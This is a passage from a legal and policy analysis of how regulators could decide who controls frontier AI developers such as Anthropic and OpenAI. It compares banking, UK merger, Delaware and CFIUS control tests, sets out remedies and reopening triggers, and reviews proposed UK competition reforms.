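#### Different thresholds

The tests disagree about whether Microsoft controls OpenAI mostly because their thresholds differ. If Microsoft's 27% stake carries votes, it could count as control under US banking law and material influence under UK law, but it would fall below the one-third minimum in Delaware's conflict-of-interest law. Congress set banking law's 25% threshold partly to keep commercial companies out of banking, Delaware's legislature wanted fewer shareholders to face lawsuits as controllers, and neither had AI developers in mind.

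Companies can also adjust their stakes to stay under a threshold. Under Google's purchase agreement, if the November purchase had taken Google above an agreed ownership limit, Google would have bought fewer shares and lent Anthropic the rest of the money through a note. Anthropic would have received the same amount, but Google's ownership percentage would have been smaller.

#### Power that nobody has used

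Every test in the table counts power even if its holder has never used it. A Delaware court examining a past deal may also ask whether a founder actually used that power, which is why Larry Ellison did not count as controlling Oracle's purchase of NetSuite. Among the trust's powers, this difference matters most for the right to remove directors. A supervisor would count that right from the day the trust received it, but a court asking who caused a particular release would give it little weight if the trustees had stayed out of the decision.

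A regulator that counts unused power can also overestimate it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no" when commercial and safety interests conflict, and recalls that most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman soon lost their own seats. Under any of these tests, a regulator examining OpenAI the day before the dismissal would have found that the nonprofit had control. That finding would have been accurate about the nonprofit's legal rights but would not have helped predict who would win the dispute. A regulator could ask Anthropic's trustees how they would carry out a similar decision, including who would run the company the next day.

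#### One controller or several

If one document names the trust as Anthropic's controller and another names the founders, both may be correct, because banking law and the CFIUS definition allow the two to have control at once. Under EU law, they would have joint control only if they had to agree on strategic decisions. The trust's directors can approve a budget without the founders' support, at least when all four of the trust's seats are full, so the trust more likely has sole control under that test. Nasdaq's definition requires one holder or group to have more than half of the voting power, which makes it the least suitable test for a company that divides its votes by subject.

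#### Contracts without votes

Amazon's position varies most across the tests because they treat contracts differently. A supply agreement can be enough for material influence in the UK, but under banking law a right to restrict a company's decisions creates a presumption of control only if the holder also has 5% of a class of voting securities.

The banking rule lets a supplier keep a powerful contract as long as its shares carry no voting rights. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights that their shares do not give them. This doesn't prove that they have used those rights to apply pressure. Legislators who borrow the banking test could close this gap by dropping the 5% requirement for contracts that restrict which models a developer trains or when it releases them.

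### What public documents cannot settle

A regulator could fill some of the uncertain cells by reading Anthropic's charter and trust agreement, which the company has filed publicly. The charter should show whether Amazon faces limits on how it can sell its Class N shares. The two documents together should show who approves the trust's fourth director and whether founders and employees can end the trust's rights.

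To fill in the cells for Amazon and Google under UK law and the CFIUS list, a regulator would need documents that Anthropic has not published in full: the blacked-out parts of the supply and financing contracts, and internal emails about any plan that Anthropic changed after a supplier objected.

Microsoft's current position is even harder to determine because OpenAI has not published a prospectus. A regulator would have to ask for the size and class of Microsoft's stake, what Microsoft can vote on, and which consent rights survived the restructuring. It should record those cells as "unknown" until it has the answers. If it writes "no control" because it has found no public evidence, a later reader could wrongly assume that the agency had read the contracts.

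## Reaching a decision while the arrangements keep changing

A regulator that asks Amazon or Microsoft for its full contracts may still be reviewing them when the companies sign new ones. The CMA had this problem with Microsoft and OpenAI, which changed important terms during its investigation of about 15 months. The law also no longer allowed the CMA to review the influence that Microsoft had gained in 2019.

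### How time limits affected the Microsoft inquiry

The CMA can refer a completed merger for in-depth investigation only within four months of the merger taking place or the important facts becoming known, whichever is later. This limit spares companies from having to separate businesses that they combined years ago. It works badly for a partnership that starts small, because the four months can pass before anyone has reason to worry.

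Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI in July 2019. If the four months began then, they ended in November 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The CMA had a second opportunity to investigate on 1 February 2023, when Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the agreements behind its $10 billion investment in OpenAI. The CMA decided not to, because Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that. Ten months later, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, it began investigating whether that influence had become control.

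*Open and shut?*, an analysis of the case by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the formal merger inquiry lasted one day, from 4 to 5 March 2025. The CMA did the rest of its work before the usual deadline of 40 working days for a first decision started to run. During those months OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft for money and compute, and Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA reduced that dependence without making a finding of control.

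A finding of control could have led to another dispute about timing. If Microsoft had gained control during the widely reported events of November 2023, the four months would normally have ended in March 2024, a year before the decision. The CMA did not have to resolve this because it found that Microsoft had not gained control.

Arrangements are likely to change during a long inquiry. Suppose two companies change an important term every five months on average, at random times. The chance that nothing changes during an inquiry of t months is e^(−t/5), which is about 5% for 15 months and 55% for three months. A regulator could therefore assess the terms in force on a stated date and require the companies to report any later change within days. It should give weight to a change made during the inquiry only if the companies commit to keeping it.

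### Fixed thresholds, open factors or presumptions

Legislators can define control by a fixed threshold, a list of factors for the regulator to weigh, or rebuttable presumptions. Companies can restructure to avoid each of these tests, as the example of an imaginary developer, Alder, and its investor, Birch, illustrates.

| Design | Example of the rule | How Birch could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Birch has control with 25% of Alder's votes | Hold 24.9% of the votes and take its other shares without votes |
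| Open factors | The regulator weighs Birch's votes, contracts and bargaining power | Let Alder win a few visible disputes, and give its views by phone |
| Rebuttable presumption | The regulator presumes control if Birch has 10% of the votes and receives 5% of Alder's spending | Keep its votes at 9.9%, or sell some of the chips through an independent dealer |

A fixed threshold is the easiest design to apply, but also the easiest to avoid. Vaithyanathan writes that advisory firms increasingly describe deal structure as a main tool for managing the risk of merger review. Avoidance is mainly a problem if Birch gives up votes and recovers the same power through a supply contract.

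Open-ended factors make avoidance harder because Birch cannot know exactly where the limit is. But companies can learn from published decisions what evidence helps. Macfarlanes concludes from the OpenAI case that concrete examples of a company acting against its investor's interests will be important in showing that the investor lacks de facto control. An investor could therefore concede some small disputes to appear not to have control. The regulator should ask how much each dispute mattered to the investor before treating it as a sign of the company's independence.

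Presumptions are probably the best choice for frontier developers, as long as the regulator can also find control based on other facts. It could announce that it will examine the whole relationship whenever a party is just below two or more of the limits. Birch would then gain little by holding 9.9% of the votes and receiving 4.9% of Alder's spending.

### Who has to prove control

The CMA has the burden of showing control, and it needs stronger evidence as an investigation proceeds. It opened the Microsoft investigation because it saw a "reasonable chance" of finding a merger that harmed competition. To refer a case for in-depth investigation, it must believe that there is or may be such a merger. At the end of the in-depth investigation, it must find that a merger more likely than not took place.

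This burden is awkward because the companies hold most of the evidence. Presumptions shift some of the work of producing it to them. In Federal Reserve hearings, presumptions operate under the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 301 generally requires the party facing a presumption to produce evidence against it, but the other side still has to persuade whoever decides the case. So an investor with credible evidence may defeat the presumption without proving that it lacks control. A legislature that wants the investor to prove this should say so in the statute.

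An AI supervisor could reasonably presume that a contract contains a disputed veto if the supplier refuses to hand the contract over. The supplier could easily rebut this by producing the document. In a lawsuit for damages, the claimant should still have to prove control, because a wrong finding in that case costs the investor much more.

### From a preliminary finding to an order

The Federal Reserve Board has a formal procedure for these disputes:

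1. The Board issues a preliminary finding of control and sends the investor the facts behind it.
2. The investor has 30 days to reply, unless the Board allows more time. It can accept the finding and either submit a plan for promptly ending the relationship or apply for approval to keep it.
3. If the investor disagrees, it can submit written evidence and request a hearing. If it does not reply in time, it loses the right to do either.
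4. The Board must order a hearing or another suitable proceeding if a company contesting the finding asks for one and important facts are in dispute.
5. The Board issues a final order. If it finds control, it can direct the investor to end the relationship or apply for approval to keep it.

The investor's evidence can describe proposed relationships as well as existing ones. This suits AI partnerships, because a supplier can offer to drop a veto and the regulator can judge the new terms openly. But the procedure sets no deadline for the Board's final order. An AI regulator should have a deadline, perhaps 90 days, or its evidence could go out of date as the CMA's did.

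The same agency also investigates and decides the case, an arrangement now disputed in Britain. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the government wants to replace the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases with committees drawn partly from the CMA's board. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb objects in its *Response to Consultation by Department for Business & Trade* (2026) that this would remove an important check. Courts currently review only whether the CMA acted lawfully and do not decide the case afresh, and companies see only the "gist" of the evidence against them. The CMA replies in its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* that at least half of each committee would come from outside its executive staff, and that an adverse finding would need a two-thirds majority.

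Cleary Gottlieb represents companies in merger cases, so it has an interest in giving them more ways to resist. Its request for access to the evidence is still a good one, because a finding of control often depends on how someone interprets a few emails, and the company that wrote them may be able to supply the missing context.

### Naming one controller, several or none

A regulator should record who has power over each important decision before choosing whom to name as the controller. For Anthropic, it would record that the trust can choose most directors, that the founders' company has power over general shareholder votes, and that Amazon's and Google's powers are unknown.

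If the regulator names only one party, everyone knows who has to answer its questions, but the others can keep using their power unsupervised. If it names several, each can blame the rest when something goes wrong. The regulator can reduce this problem by assigning each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. For example, it could require Anthropic's trust to explain how it would replace directors who ignored a serious safety warning, and require the founders' company to report any plan to vote for a merger. Anthropic would remain responsible for its models.

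The regulator can also conclude that nobody outside the developer controls it, and may still be able to restrict what a powerful supplier does. Vaithyanathan reports that in June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp's business interface. The Commission did not have to show that Meta controlled those rivals. An AI regulator with similar powers could forbid a cloud company from cutting off a developer's access to chips without several months' notice.

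### Choosing a remedy

If a regulator finds that another party controls a developer, it need not end their relationship. The remedy should depend on which of the controlling party's powers worries the regulator and how much the developer needs that party.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the relationship | The investor gives up the ties that gave it control | The developer may lose chips or money that it cannot replace |
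| Passivity commitment | The investor keeps its shares but promises not to use them to influence the company | The investor may still have power as a supplier |
| CFIUS mitigation agreement | The companies accept conditions such as limits on access to technology and outside audits | The government may learn of a breach too late |
| Divestiture | The investor sells its shares or part of the business | The supply contract may continue, and the investor keeps what it has learned |

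Investors who made passivity commitments to the Federal Reserve typically promised not to seek more than a minor place on a bank's board or try to influence its lending or staffing. The Federal Reserve stopped routinely requesting these commitments when it adopted its presumptions in 2020. They would do little about Amazon's position at Anthropic, because Amazon has no ordinary votes. A useful commitment from Amazon would cover its chips, prices and confidential information, but would be harder to check than a promise about votes.

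Ordering Amazon to sell its Anthropic shares could make matters worse, because the shares generally gain votes when sold and a single buyer could become a large new voting shareholder. To prevent that, the regulator would have to require a sale to many small buyers or persuade Anthropic to buy the shares back.

Removing one contractual right is often the better remedy. If Birch controls Alder through its veto over Alder's other cloud partners, Birch can give up the veto and keep supplying chips.

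#### A commitment that failed

T-Mobile US, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, signed a mitigation agreement with CFIUS in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. In August 2024, CFIUS disclosed that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for breaking the agreement. It found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger and said the data had stayed within the law-enforcement community.

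CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security and that the late reports had delayed its response. It made the penalty public three years after the last incident. A similar delay would be much worse if someone had copied a developer's model weights, because no fine could recover the copy. A mitigation agreement with a developer should therefore give an outside monitor direct access to security records, so the government does not depend on the company to report its own failures.

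The monitor also needs the right expertise. The CMA shared responsibility for a remedy in the merger of Vodafone and Three with a sector regulator, and describes the experience as constructive. This suggests that agencies can cooperate well, though it does not show whether the companies have kept their promises. A competition authority could similarly monitor a cloud company's prices while an AI safety body checked who had access to the weights.

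### Events that should reopen a finding

A finding should include a list of events that the companies must report.

| Event | How control could change | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New funding round | An investor gains a veto or a board seat, or older stakes shrink | The new investors' rights as well as their percentages |
| Conversion of non-voting stock | The holder or a buyer gains votes | Everyone's share of the votes after the conversion |
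| Change in exclusivity | A supplier gains or loses the power to block other partners | Whether another supplier has working chips available |
| A founder's departure | The remaining founders' votes become more concentrated, or staff follow the founder | The founders' voting agreement and any plans by staff to leave |
| Listing on a stock exchange | Private investors lose special rights, or the public gains votes | Which private agreements are still in force |

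In November 2026, Anthropic listed its shares and received a large new investment from its business partners. A regulator that had made a finding in October on who controlled the company would have had to review it almost immediately. It could have kept its findings on the trust and reopened only those on the shareholders and suppliers.

Both the developer and its partner should have to report new terms, since one of them may consider a term too minor to mention. The time limit for a new review should start when the regulator receives the full documents. If it starts at the press announcement, the companies could use up most of it by answering questions slowly.

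Regulators also need to check every year who controls a developer, because some changes happen gradually. A supplier's share of a developer's compute can rise from 30% to 60% over a year without a new contract. The companies should be able to request a review when an investor loses power. Otherwise, the investor could keep duties that its remaining power no longer justifies.

### Proposals to change the law

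#### A closed list of factors in the UK

In January 2026, the British government proposed to limit what the CMA can consider when it looks for material influence or de facto control. The list in the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* covers:

- shareholdings or votes, for example of at least 15%, or a smaller stake combined with other factors
- rights to sit on the board or appoint directors
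- special votes or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

The government would keep the power to amend the list. Ministers would also keep the open test for mergers that affect media plurality, financial stability or a public health emergency.

The proposal had not become law by late October. The King's Speech of 13 May announced a Competition Reform Bill to clarify the CMA's tests, and *Thursday 14th May 2026* (Campbell, 2026) lists it among the bills the government planned to introduce. But on 30 October the Department for Business and Trade was still analysing the responses to its consultation. The department's website attributes the proposals to the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so a successor will have to decide what to do with them.

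The strongest objection to the list is that it would change very little. "Commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements" could describe almost any AI partnership. Davis Polk expects the CMA to keep wide discretion, and Norton Rose Fulbright thinks the changes are unlikely to make much practical difference. The CMA supports the list partly because it matches what the agency already does.

The list would leave out an investor's industry expertise and a founder's hold over the staff. Macfarlanes points out that expertise can contribute to material influence, because managers may follow an investor's advice more than its stake would justify. An investor could try to avoid review by advising the developer informally, without a consultancy contract.

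Cleary Gottlieb wants a rule that an investor must hold at least 25% of the shares or votes to have material influence. That would be much more predictable, but it would exclude Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic no matter what their contracts allowed them to do. Other investors could stop at 24% and negotiate for vetoes. For AI developers, the government's vague list is better.

#### Limits on who can invest in developers

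Some proposals would prevent conflicts of interest instead of reviewing each deal. Vaithyanathan mentions plans to stop chip designers from investing in AI developers and to bar cloud providers from competing in foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build. A cloud company without its own model would have less reason to delay a developer's access to chips, although the developer could still depend on that company.

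The main objection is that such limits could protect the largest developers from competition. Business partners supplied roughly a fifth of the money Anthropic raised from share sales in November, so it could probably manage without their money. A new developer that cannot yet sell shares to the public might have nobody else willing to pay for its first large training run.

A ban on buying shares would also be easy to avoid. Broadcom already finances Anthropic's chips by accepting notes instead of cash, and Google has promised to support loans for data centres it does not own. A chip company could offer credit or large discounts instead of investing and obtain similar promises in return. If legislators banned such credit and discounts too, they would prohibit ordinary business terms such as payment by instalments.

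Legislators would also need to define "chip designer" carefully. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and OpenAI is designing one with Broadcom. A broad definition could stop OpenAI from investing in a smaller AI company.

#### Reviewing accumulated dependence

Vaithyanathan considers extending merger review, or advance rules like the EU's Digital Markets Act, to the dependence that builds up across several deals. Regulators could then act before a young developer became tied to one supplier. The main objection is that this would also cover ordinary investment, unless it were limited to frontier developers and their largest partners. She adds that regulators would need new kinds of evidence to distinguish such dependence from ordinary investment.

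That evidence could be how long a developer would be unable to train a competitive model if a supplier left, which was nine months for Alder in the earlier example. A rule could require a review whenever this period exceeded six months.

Companies would dispute the estimates, and some would try to avoid the rule. Alder could sign a standby contract with a supplier that had no spare chips, so the regulator would have to check that the chips existed. Birch could also escape review by agreeing to give as much notice as Alder would need to replace it, but Birch would then lose most of its power to threaten Alder, and the regulator would have much less to review.
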